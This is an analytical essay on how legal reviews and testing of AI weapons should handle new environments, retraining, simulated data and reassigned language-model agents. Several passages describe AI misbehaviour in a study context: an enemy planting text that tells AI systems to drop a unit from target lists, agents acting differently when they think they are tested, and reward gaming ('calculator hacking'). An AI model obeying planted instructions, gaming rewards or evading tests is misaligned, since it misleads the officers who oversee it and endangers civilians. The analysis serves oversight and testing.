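A legal review has to consider the place of attack, because a strike can be disproportionate even when the software identifies its target correctly. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, where strikes are more likely to succeed. Human operators decide whether to attack. Attacking people at home puts their families and neighbours at risk, so he argues that the legal review must warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate before each strike.

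### Writing the environment into the approval

Reviewers can avoid much of the argument about whether an environment is "new" by stating the conditions their approval covers. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist to ensure they use the vehicle only in the first set of conditions. If technical experts can't show that an AI system is predictable, Buchan recommends stricter limits, such as defensive use only, stable environments or direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to keep the weapon out of service.

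An approval of the drone for "open desert, daylight, no more than one civilian vehicle per ten square kilometres" would exclude farmland, however "new" is defined. If the approval required only that the drone's use "comply with the law of armed conflict", the commander would have to work out, without the test data, in which environments the detector can tell a tank from a tractor.

The choice is then between a further review and operational legal advice, which a military lawyer gives a commander about a particular mission. Experts at a 2023 meeting, whose report Buchan cites, thought that commanders and their lawyers could choose more easily if they knew the conditions under which reviewers had approved a weapon. Operational advice is quicker and is based on the actual valley. In a further review, reviewers can order new tests, which matters more if the doubt is about the detector's behavior.

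This distinction is particularly important in the United States because its defence department told researchers in 2017 that it had no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare. Lawyers reviewing a weapon would, however, often consider a new method suggested for it. Legal advisers must also be available at every level of command to advise on operations. A commander who sends an unmodified drone to the woods can therefore expect legal advice, but the adviser may not have seen the detector's test results.

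The conditions of an approval could also include a point at which use of the system must stop. In a 2019 post on an ICRC blog, which was not a statement of ICRC policy, Dustin Lewis suggested that reviewers assess whether they can set thresholds for switching a system off or reviewing it again. Such a threshold would connect the legal approval to the monitoring that testers already need. For example, if a random sample showed more than a stated share of false alarms on civilian vehicles, the approval would lapse until somebody reviewed the evidence.

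### Weapons that go on learning

If developers freeze a detector before delivery, it stays the same wherever the army uses it. But some future weapons may keep learning after deployment, and a new environment will then change the weapon too. After a month of learning from its own flights over woodland, a drone will have a different detector from the one that lawyers reviewed. The two readings of "new" then lead to the same conclusion, because the change of setting modifies the weapon.

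One widely supported proposal is to periodically review weapons that continue to learn in the field. But Article 36 exists to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and with a review every three months, reviewers might discover in March that a drone had been making unlawful attacks since January. Periodic reviews can meet the purpose of the rule only if each one covers everything the weapon might plausibly learn before the next, which in practice means restricting what it can learn.

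Learning that makes a weapon better at its original task is easier to accept than learning that changes its legal risks. Suppose an anti-tank drone learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank. It still attacks the same targets, and if the risk to bystanders does not rise, a new review seems unnecessary. But if it learns to hit more tanks by firing when they pass close to houses, its success rate may improve while civilians face a danger that the original reviewers never considered. The designers would have to prevent that kind of learning or ensure that it triggers a new review.

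Although Buchan accepts that learning systems may develop behaviour that breaks the law, he rejects continuous review as a legal requirement. His material-change test could deal with such behaviour, but only if somebody notices the change. If a hundred drones each learn from different flights, reviewers may face a hundred slightly different weapons, some in places no technical expert can reach. Freezing the software between updates is simpler, because it gives reviewers one version to examine and leaves the more familiar question of when an update needs a review.

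### Tyres on tanks

*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough for the Lieber Institute, describes a scenario raised at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. Engineers update the software, but the update has to reach the front within hours, not weeks or months, because the enemy will soon change its disguise again.

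The tyres alone make the weapon less useful but not less lawful. A drone that flies past a disguised tank harms no civilian, and as Buchan notes, Article 36 doesn't require a review of how efficient a weapon is. The legal risk arises when engineers fix the problem by retraining the detector on pictures of tanks covered in tyres, because it may then classify a large shape covered in tyres as a tank. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over their silage, so a retrained drone could find every tank in the valley and also attack the farms.

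The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), the current Army Regulation 27-53, requires a legal review before any weapon enters service and also covers later changes. According to McKee and Colclough, if soldiers alter a weapon already in service in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the weapon needs a new one. The passage quoted in Ronald Alcala's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (Lieber Institute, 2023) compares the changed weapon with the "system or capability described in the legal review request". As with Directive 3000.09, the need for a new review therefore depends heavily on the wording of an earlier document.

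The drone's intended use is still to attack tanks, which suggests that the earlier legal opinion survives the retraining. It is harder to say whether its anticipated effects have changed, because they include its mistakes, and nobody knows how it treats silage until someone tests it. The retraining looks minor to an engineer, who sees a few hundred new pictures, but it could be substantial for a farmer whose silage the drone might mistake for a tank. Alcala's test has the same difficulty. He would require a full national review when a modification significantly alters a weapon's mission, purpose or performance, or raises doubts about its legality. Under his test, an artillery shell with a modestly longer range needs no new review, but one that scatters smaller bombs does. Reviewers can see those differences in the shell's design, but they need tests to find out whether a detector has changed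 in what it confuses with a tank.

| Position | Drone retrained for tyres | Unmodified drone sent to the woods |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide | New review | Not on the list, though reviews must consider expected use |
| Britain's 2016 statement | New review if capability changes | New review if the move changes the drone's use |
| Buchan | New review if the change is material | Probably none |
| U.S. Army regulation | New review if use or effects change substantially | Probably none, since nobody has modified it |

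Under the last two positions, as under Directive 3000.09, the retrained drone is more likely to get a review than the unmodified one, even if the unmodified one is more dangerous.

One sensible approach is to presume that the tyre update needs a legal check, but keep the check small. Lawyers don't have to reconsider whether the warhead causes unnecessary suffering, because the warhead hasn't changed. They need evidence about how the retrained detector treats civilian objects with tyres on or near them. If it raises no false alarms on 300 independent pictures of such objects, engineers can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on objects of that kind is below 1%. A scout drone might collect the pictures in a day. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many farms are in the valley.

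### Who should review a model that engineers retrained overnight?

For the US Army, the answer at present is normally a central legal office, the National Security Law Division, acting for the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer. McKee and Colclough call this centralised process a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. Suppose the enemy changes its disguise every week and a review takes three. By the time the lawyers approve a model, the enemy will have abandoned the disguise it was trained to recognise. They propose three changes:

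- Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval passing up the legal chain as a weapon matures.
- The central office could review a base system once and let commanders and lawyers in a theatre of war review later modifications. The Army would also define more strictly when retraining counts as substantial.
- A streamlined central board could put urgent cases first, with AI helping to screen and rank them.

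Local review has some precedent. Alcala argues that military lawyers in the field could decide whether a modified weapon needs a full review, since the protocol already requires legal advisers who can guide commanders on the law of war. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought such a lawyer's advice could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon. Vestner and Borgesano say that Germany reviews cyber tools while it plans the operations that will use them.

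Soldiers in Ukraine have shown why armies want this flexibility. They adapted ordinary grenades for commercial drones to drop, adding 3D-printed fins and impact fuses, and shared designs with other units in chat groups with little oversight. A rule requiring national approval before they started work on a modification would have discouraged them. Alcala notes that international law requires a review of significant changes before use, but doesn't require permission to start making them.

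Speed may be a weaker argument for delegation than it appears. Alcala quotes W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003 and knew of no backlog. When an urgent request involved a weapon they had already reviewed, lawyers answered verbally and followed up in writing within a day or two. His experience suggests that a central office can be fast if it has enough people and the evidence is ready, although he was not dealing with neural networks that change every week, and there might be far more requests now. For a retrained detector, collecting the evidence may take longer than writing the legal opinion.

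The more serious objection to local review is a lack of expertise. Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers at the front will always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or access to people who do. They may also lack the specialised legal knowledge, because Article 36 covers human rights law and environmental law as well as the law of war. A brigade lawyer can read that the retrained model finds 94% of disguised tanks, but would need to be familiar with the training data to ask whether any of the test pictures contained silage. However, the brigade lawyer may know about nearby farms that the central office has never heard of.

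Independence is harder to provide. A lawyer at the front works beside a commander who wants the update tonight and whose soldiers are dying because the drone can't see the tanks. Most such lawyers would try to be objective, but all the pressure on them is to approve the update, and secrecy makes it unlikely that any outsider will check the result. Parks also argued from the treaty's negotiating history that reviewing new weapons is a responsibility of national government. On that view, a local lawyer may advise on whether a change requires a full review but may not carry one out. Delegation could also lead one theatre to approve a model that another has rejected.

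McKee and Colclough's second proposal handles these objections best, provided that the central office does more in the first review than approve a base system. The office could also specify which tests every retrained version must pass, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate on civilian objects, and the kinds of change that local lawyers in the theatre may not approve. Those lawyers would then check whether an update met the requirements in a place they know. They could do the same when a commander wanted to take an unmodified drone into the woods, but the proposal doesn't currently cover that case because it delegates only the review of modifications.

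### Where the UN talks stood after November 2026

A new treaty could settle what a change of environment requires, but states are not close to agreeing on one. They have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties, meeting in Geneva in November 2026, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The parties agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

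The states' expert group had prepared draft elements before its final session, which began on 31 August. The ICRC (2026) welcomed them as a record of where states were converging but wanted more. Its working paper recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature wherever it is, whereas a farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use or circumstances, for example when troops move in. The second rule would therefore exclude the targets whose legal status depends most on their surroundings, so a new environment would raise fewer legal questions.

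It would not stop a detector from mistaking a tractor for a tank. Neither recommendation would require a state to review a weapon again after moving it. The Geneva outcome leaves open whether a later instrument will contain such a duty. Until one does, the parties to Additional Protocol I apply Article 36 using their own interpretations of "new", and the United States follows its own policy.

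## Can simulated data stand in for the real environment?

An army reassessing its drone for woodland needs pictures of armoured vehicles among trees, and it may have very few. It can drive its own vehicles into a wood, but it can't do the same with the enemy's. Synthetic data, which comes from a simulator or generative model instead of a recording of the world, seems to solve this problem. Engineers can create pictures of any vehicle in any wood, in any weather or light, and they already know the correct answer for each one.

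An army can use simulated scenes for training, testing or deciding what to test outdoors. A simulator good enough for one of these uses may be unfit for another.

| Use | Drone example | Effect of an error in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train the detector on rendered tanks under trees | Lower accuracy, which a real test can reveal |
| Test evidence | Count how many rendered tanks the detector finds | A wrong score, which more simulated tests will not correct |
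| Search for hard conditions | Fly the drone in the real conditions that gave trouble in simulation | A wasted flight, or a dangerous condition left untested |

The simulation-to-reality gap is the performance a system loses when it moves from simulation to the real world. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats it as a form of distribution shift. The gap's causes include differences in object appearance, sensor behaviour, background clutter and scene layout.

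### Rendering, random variation and a little real data

Engineers render a training image by placing a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene, choosing the light and camera position, and having a graphics program draw the result. They then vary the conditions at random, a technique called domain randomisation, hoping the range will include the real conditions. They often also fine-tune the AI model on a small number of real images or mix those images into the training data.

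In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how much each kind of training image contributes. They used photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 personnel carrier. They rendered 150 images of each vehicle, varying its rotation, surface texture and distance from the camera. They also fine-tuned FLUX, a model that generates images from text, on either 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle, and used it to generate another 150 images of each.

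The researchers trained a detector on different mixtures and tested it on 449 real photographs. Their main score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses vehicles, mislabels them or raises false alarms.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
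| Real, FLUX and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |

A detector trained only on the 2,250 rendered images scored 26.6, far below one trained on just 120 real photographs. Adding the rendered images to those photographs raised the score by 15 points, but the gain shrank to about 5 points with 24 real photographs of each vehicle. The best scores, 82.7 and 89.3, came from also using outlines of the 3D models to control the pose of the vehicles that FLUX drew.

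These figures slightly understate the need for real data, because every version of the detector used another 10 real photographs per vehicle to select the best point in training. The test was also fairly easy, because its photographs came from the same web collection as the training photographs and most showed vehicles close up. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would find half-hidden tanks from the air. For the drone, they give some reason to collect a few hundred real images of vehicles in woods first, then use rendering to get more out of them.

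### SAMPLE and the danger of matching too well

Radar is the field where researchers have tried hardest to train AI systems without real images. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects, and it works at night and through cloud. Every real image requires a flight, so researchers still depend on MSTAR, a decades-old American collection of radar images of military vehicles.

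In 2019 the US Air Force's research laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs MSTAR images with simulated images of the same vehicles. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the dataset's makers used photographs from the original measurements to set the position of doors and hatches on their 3D models. Such details matter because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres. The makers wanted to remove every avoidable difference so that researchers could study the rest. The remaining differences were still large. A network trained on real images was nearly perfect on real images from a similar angle, while one trained only on simulated images did far worse.

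Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) then trained networks entirely on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the real ones. A plain network was right 64% of the time. Adding noise to the training images and using other standard techniques raised accuracy to 91%, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95%.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, suspected that the simulated images resembled the test images too closely. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real image to line up with its simulated partner, which nobody could do in the field without already knowing what the vehicle was. Camus et al. undid the shift and added real images of other T-72 tanks and BMP-2 fighting vehicles with different equipment. The best score fell from 91% to 49%, and randomly shifting the training images raised it to only 66%.

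They also made their own simulated images, using vehicle models downloaded from the internet. Their model of one truck was 40 centimetres too long, and they had mistakenly modelled a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. When trained on these images, the method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% on real images. Training on the simulated images had gone smoothly every time, with no sign of this failure.

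The researchers reached 75% by combining two methods. They randomly varied the background, the radar's noise and resolution, and the vehicle's position. They also used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training image to make the model more likely to get it wrong. In one comparison, random variation raised accuracy by 25 points over the worst fixed background level they tried, but by only 7 points over the best, so random variation is most useful when engineers don't know the right setting.

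One result in the same study favours simulation. A network trained on real images of one T-72 recognised that tank 93% of the time but other T-72s only 72% of the time. Models trained on simulated images recognised T-72s 77% of the time. The networks and training methods differed, and the researchers checked only two kinds of vehicle, so the simulated images may not account for all of the improvement. Still, simulated images of roughly the right conditions may be more useful than real images of the wrong ones. An army with a thousand desert photographs and a decent woodland simulator should probably use both.

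### How much the physics matters

Later radar work shows how much the result depends on the simulator's design. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators using the same vehicle models and learning method. MOCEM identifies the few types of reflection that usually dominate a radar image, while Salsa traces rays bouncing around the vehicle. Classifiers trained on MOCEM's images were right on 80.6% of real MSTAR images, compared with 86.4% for those trained on Salsa's. Training on both raised the figure to 87.9%. The most common confusion was between the T-72 and the similar T-62.

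In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied only the ground under the vehicles. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on rough soil.

| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
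| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Rough, worst of nine surfaces | 82.3% |
| Rough, best of nine surfaces | 86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces mixed | 86.5% |

Averaging five of the models trained on mixed surfaces raised accuracy to 87%. A developer who had simulated only flat ground would have lost about seven points of accuracy, and would have needed real images to discover the loss.

The best single surface may be the one most like the MSTAR site, since the researchers believe all the vehicles stood in the same field. Mixing the surfaces avoids having to guess which one is right. Years of tests on the same collection may also have gradually fitted the method to it. The 2025 study partly addresses this concern by reporting similar results from a blind test with different vehicles and a different radar, but it gives no figures for that test.

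The radar models' 87% and the TNO detector's 26.6 are scores on different measures. The radar models also only had to name one vehicle in each small image, and they learned from about ten times as many simulated images, with much more random variation. The two results therefore don't show that simulation works for radar and fails for photographs.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Drone racing shows how a little real data can correct a simulator. In *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) trained a drone in simulation with randomly varied lighting and gates, then flew it without fine-tuning on real data. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) added real measurements to train Swift, a drone that raced human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates.

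Swift first learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. The researchers then flew it around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and added a correction for the difference:

real acceleration ≈ simulated acceleration + correction(drone's state, thrust)

The software calculated the correction for a given moment by averaging the errors at the five most similar moments in the recordings. A second model reproduced the drift in Swift's estimate of its position during fast flight. The researchers then continued training Swift in the corrected simulator.

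Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions and set the fastest race time by half a second. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it in simulation with three alternatives, including one trained with random variation. All three could finish the course under ideal conditions, but none completed a lap once they added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. The alternatives did better when they received the same real data about sensor errors as Swift, but only Swift finished reliably.

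The correction was specific to one track, because the real flights took place where Swift would race. Swift could fail if a change in lighting altered the track's appearance, and a new track would need new recordings. The army's equivalent would be a short flight over the actual woods while someone recorded where the vehicles were. That correction would apply to similar woods in the same season.

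Some systems can estimate, as they fly, those differences between simulation and real flight that their designers anticipated. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a later racing system trained in simulation, works from simplified camera images and has flown at up to 21 metres per second. As its battery runs down, it estimates the highest speed its motors can still reach and adjusts its path.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

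The best-known military example of moving from simulation to reality is the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2020 AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another, and the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022 four teams of developers loaded their agents onto the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

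The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight, but this average doesn't measure the simulation-to-reality gap, because Kohler gives no breakdown of the changes and some may have added features.

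In 2023 the agents flew against a human-piloted F-16. They progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these dogfights. This was a considerable success for agents trained in simulation, though it came after months of corrections.

The teams replaced simulated parts of the environment with real ones in stages, first the aircraft and then the opponent. This makes it easier to identify which simulated part was wrong when an agent behaves unexpectedly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly simulator-trained agents to check how live flight differs from simulation. The team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. An army could do the same by flying its armed drone over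 real woods with the weapons disabled.

### Does simulating an environment make it familiar?

The contractor in the earlier coverage example had photographed only 3 of the 18 combinations of terrain, season and viewing angle. A renderer could generate images of the other 15 in an afternoon. A coverage measure would then show no gap, and the contractor could argue that woodland in autumn was no longer new to the detector.

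Simulated data can partly stand in for the real environment. The French radar models identified 87% of real vehicles correctly without having trained on any real images. Simulated snow images would also let the army reweight its old results for a snowy region, which it could not do without any snow images. But the new estimate would be right only if the system were as accurate in real snow as in simulated snow, and only tests in real snow can establish that.

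A simulator also contains only what its designers thought to include. Suppose the army retrains its drone to recognise tanks disguised with tyres, using ten million rendered scenes of farmland. If nobody modelled the farmers' silage heaps, those scenes provide no evidence about whether the drone will attack the heaps. Randomising the scenes doesn't help, because it varies only the factors the designers listed, within the ranges they chose. In the 2022 radar study, the researchers varied the background level between −20 and −5 decibels, and the real average was about −15. If the real average had been 0, extra images within that range would not have covered it.

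Image generators such as FLUX partly escape this limit, since they are trained on huge collections of pictures and can add details that weren't in the prompt. But they can also omit details that were. Fokkinga and colleagues prompted FLUX for an armoured vehicle seen from the front and to one side, partly hidden behind boulders. FLUX often did not follow such instructions and produced vehicles seen from the front or slightly to one side. If the army counted conditions from the text prompts, it would record hundreds of vehicles as half-hidden when they were in plain view.

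A coverage table should therefore count real and simulated images separately. A combination that appears only in simulation is a better starting point than one that is missing altogether, but the army should still treat it as new until a real test supports it.

### When one simulator makes both the training and the test images

Suppose the contractor's woodland simulator spaces its trees too evenly, so that every vehicle shows at least a third of its hull. In the real wood, 40% of vehicles are better hidden than that. The detector finds 95% of the vehicles that show a third or more and 30% of the others. In the real wood it will find:

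0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30% = 69%

The contractor tests the detector on 10,000 new simulated vehicles and it finds 95% of them, with a margin of error of 0.4 points either way. None of these images appeared in training, so the test looks fair. But it contains no well-hidden vehicles, for the same reason that the training data contained none. The error in the reported figure has two parts:

real rate − reported rate = (real rate − true rate in simulation) + (true rate in simulation − reported rate)

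The first bracket is the simulation-to-reality gap, here −26 points, and the second is sampling error. Rendering more test images shrinks the sampling error but doesn't change the gap, no matter how many the contractor renders. In a test with only 100 vehicles in a real wood, the system would find about 69 of them, give or take 9, which is enough to show that the 95% figure is wrong.

In the 2026 radar study, Camus and colleagues made simulated counterparts of all 3,203 real test images, using the same simulator that had produced the training images. Their models averaged 93.6% accuracy on the simulated images and about 87% on the real ones, so they made roughly twice as many mistakes on real images, even though the researchers had altered the simulated test images to make them harder and so imitate the reality gap.

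Simulated test data can also lead developers to choose the wrong system. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025), researchers trained traffic detectors on different mixtures of real data and data from CARLA, a driving simulator. On a validation set that was 47% simulated, detectors trained on balanced mixtures did best, and one trained mostly on real data did much worse. But on entirely real test data, detectors did better the more real data they were trained on.

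Testing on images from a different simulator can expose some of these errors, if that simulator doesn't share them. MOCEM and Salsa find reflections in different ways, but the 2025 comparison used the same vehicle models in both. If a model truck is too long, it will be too long in both simulators, so testing on the other simulator's images won't expose the error.

### Why the simulator needs its own case for fitness

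A simulator is a model in Parker's sense, so an evaluator has to ask whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires the department's organisations to accredit simulations "for a specific intended use", which means officially certifying that they are acceptable for that use. Accreditation relies on validation, which here means determining how accurately the simulation represents the world for the intended use.

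The military standard MIL-STD-3022 provides templates for documents that should "demonstrate fitness for the intended use", as quoted in PPI's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations*. Evaluators write an accreditation plan that sets the criteria, a plan for checking the simulation, and a report on each. If a simulation included an enemy tank in a wood, the Defense Intelligence Agency would make the final decision on whether the tank was realistic, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain.

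Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace live data in an operational test. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), testers must decide at the start how much uncertainty they will accept. They cannot accredit a simulation until they have validated it for the intended "region of the operational envelope". If they validated it earlier for another use, they must review whether it suits the new one.

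When the army moves the drone to the woods, it is therefore using the simulator for a new environment too. A simulator that reproduces bare sand well may reproduce leaves badly, and the army needs real data from woodland to find out. Simulation can reduce the number of real images the army needs, but these rules still require some.

Accreditation for one use shouldn't carry over to another. TNO's rendered images were useful for training, raising the detector's score by up to 15 points. But a detector trained only on them did so badly on real photographs that it would be rash to treat its score on rendered test images as evidence of real performance. If a contractor calls its simulator "validated", the army has to ask what purpose it was validated for.

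### Choosing which conditions to test for real

Simulation carries less risk when testers use it to decide where to fly than when they use it to replace flights. The 2026 radar study found that ground roughness could change accuracy by about four points, while moisture made little difference. A test team with few flights could reasonably vary roughness first. If the simulator is wrong about moisture, a few flights over wet ground might reveal that.

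Suppose the army can afford 60 test flights over woodland. It could simulate 10,000 combinations of light, tree cover and vehicle position, then use 40 flights to recreate those in which the detector did worst. It should choose the conditions for the other 20 at random from those it expects in the real region. A simulator with no silage heaps can't reveal a problem with silage, but a random flight might. The random flights also give a fair estimate of average performance, unlike the other 40, which the army chose for being difficult.

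### What real checks can establish about the rest

An army cannot test everything live. It may not have the enemy's newest air-defence system, and it cannot test an armed drone over an inhabited village. The manual allows simulation for threats that testers cannot obtain and for scenarios that are too large or dangerous to stage. Without simulation, the army would know even less about how its drone would perform in these cases.

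The manual asks testers to follow a loop of "predict, live test, refine". They predict a result in simulation, check it in a live test and use the difference to improve the simulator. They can also use the difference to correct the simulated score. Suppose they simulate *N* conditions, recreate a random sample of *n* of them in the real world, and score each result as 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

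estimated real accuracy = average of all *N* simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the *n* live tests

The simulator's value depends on whether the detector fails on the same cases in simulation as in reality. Suppose *N* is 10,000, *n* is 100 and the detector is right in 75 of the live tests.

| | Poor simulator | Good simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both simulation and reality | 73 | 73 |
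| Right only in simulation | 22 | 3 |
| Right only in reality | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong in both | 3 | 22 |
| Average simulated result | 95% | 76% |
| Estimated real accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Margin of error | About 9 points | About 4.5 points |

The live tests alone would give an estimate of 75% with a margin of about 8.5 points. The poor simulator does not improve this estimate, although the live tests show that its results are 20 points too high. The good simulator cuts the margin nearly in half. Achieving the same reduction without it would take three to four times as many live tests.

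The margin applies only to conditions that could have appeared in the live sample. For other conditions, testers have to assume that the gap is not much larger than in the conditions they tried. They can make this assumption more plausible by testing parts of the situation separately. For example, they could fly the drone near one real jammer, then two, and test its detector on vehicles parked around an empty farm. If the simulator predicts all of these results well, the army has some reason to trust its prediction for ten jammers around a village. But the jammers might interfere with the drone in a way that appears only when there are many of them, so a test report should state the assumption where a commander will see it.

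For a detector, at least, the live tests measure the same behaviour that the army will see later. A language model acting as an agent, however, may behave differently if it mistakes real use for a test. The army can keep correcting the simulator after the drone enters service, because the manual lists combat as a source of live data, but one-sided strike reports would bias the corrections.

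## What is a new environment for a general-purpose model?

The drone's detector does one job, and most of its environment is what its camera sees. A large language model, which learns from huge collections of text, has no single intended use. It can summarise a patrol report, translate an intercepted message or write software, depending on what someone types. Its environment consists of the prompt, the documents it receives, the tools it can call, its permissions, the people who use its answers and any other AI systems that send it messages. Engineers call the model an agent when it works through a task in several steps and chooses its own tools.

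An army can change every one of these without altering the model or moving it to another building. A rule that requires reassessment only for new terrain or new software would not cover any of these changes.

### From drafting reports to ranking targets

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses a language-model assistant to draft its daily intelligence report from patrol notes. An officer who has read the same notes corrects each draft. After this has worked well for six months, the commander asks the assistant to rank targets for the artillery. The task is new, although the model, the headquarters and the valley where the brigade operates are unchanged.

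| Part of the environment | Drafting reports | Ranking targets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Summarise today's patrols" | "Give me the ten best targets by midnight" |
| Documents | Patrol notes that an officer has read | Intercepts, drone alarms and web posts that nobody has checked |
| Tools | Search of one folder | Live map, web search, requests for drone flights |
| Permissions | Write a draft | Add entries to the list the gunners work from |
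| Users | An officer who knows the sources | Artillery planners short of time |
| Other agents | None | One that models supplies and one that models strikes |

The six good months are weak evidence for the new role, partly because the assistant's answers serve a different purpose in a target list. Suppose the assistant described 1,000 buildings, recognised 18 of the 20 enemy command posts among them and mistook 10 other buildings for command posts. Its overall accuracy would be 98.8%, but, as with the drone's alarms where tanks were rare, many of its positive identifications would be wrong. More than a third of the buildings listed as command posts (10 of 28) would be something else.

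The officer's corrections also contributed to the good record. An artillery planner who sees only the list at midnight can't supply them.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, make a similar point about civil organisations. The same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent that changes operational records, and testing the model alone cannot justify deploying either. They propose an "operating envelope" that lists the actions, data and tools an agent may use, which actions need approval and when the agent must hand over to a person. It resembles a driverless car's operational design domain, but specifies permissions instead of roads and weather.

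Cuneo and colleagues also sort agents into five levels of independence. Drafting reports falls under the lowest level, "assist". Ranking targets for officers to decide on falls under the next, "recommend", so the commander's request moves the assistant up by only one level. They warn that the levels don't measure risk and that a recommendation can have serious effects even if the agent takes no action itself. So far they have applied the method only to a fictional bank.

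### Why a new tool can matter more than a new region

If the brigade took the drafting assistant to the next valley, place names and enemy units would change, but the assistant would do the same job under the same checks. A valley where people spoke another language might be a bigger change. Connecting the assistant to the web would let the enemy write some of its input. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction as well as data. An enemy could post a message telling AI systems to leave a certain unit off their lists, and checking the message's format would not reveal the problem.

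There is some evidence that tools matter more than a change in what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last answer and had a newer model write its own. They used the newer model's rate of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the measure that developers reward in training. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

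The researchers then separated two causes of error: the difference between older and newer conversations, and the difference between their test set-up and the real product, including how well they had imitated its tools. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, their largest error would have been only about 2.5 times. But both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT users, so the experiment doesn't show that tools matter more than a move to a completely different group of users. Still, it gives an army a reason to test an assistant with the actual map software and databases it will use.

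### Who would notice that the role has changed?

An approval for "AI in intelligence" would cover both of the assistant's roles. Wood and colleagues argue that researchers and regulators should avoid debating "AI" as a single category wherever they can, because criticisms of one type of system often don't apply to another. They treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with separate problems. Even a product name can be too broad. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of their examples, combines image recognition, text analysis, automatic alerts and a system for answering questions in plain English.

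Their categories don't fully solve the problem, because they classify systems and mostly set aside how people deploy them. The brigade's assistant is one piece of software but belongs in both categories. It would be better to assess a specific version of the assistant in one role, with its tools, permissions and users.

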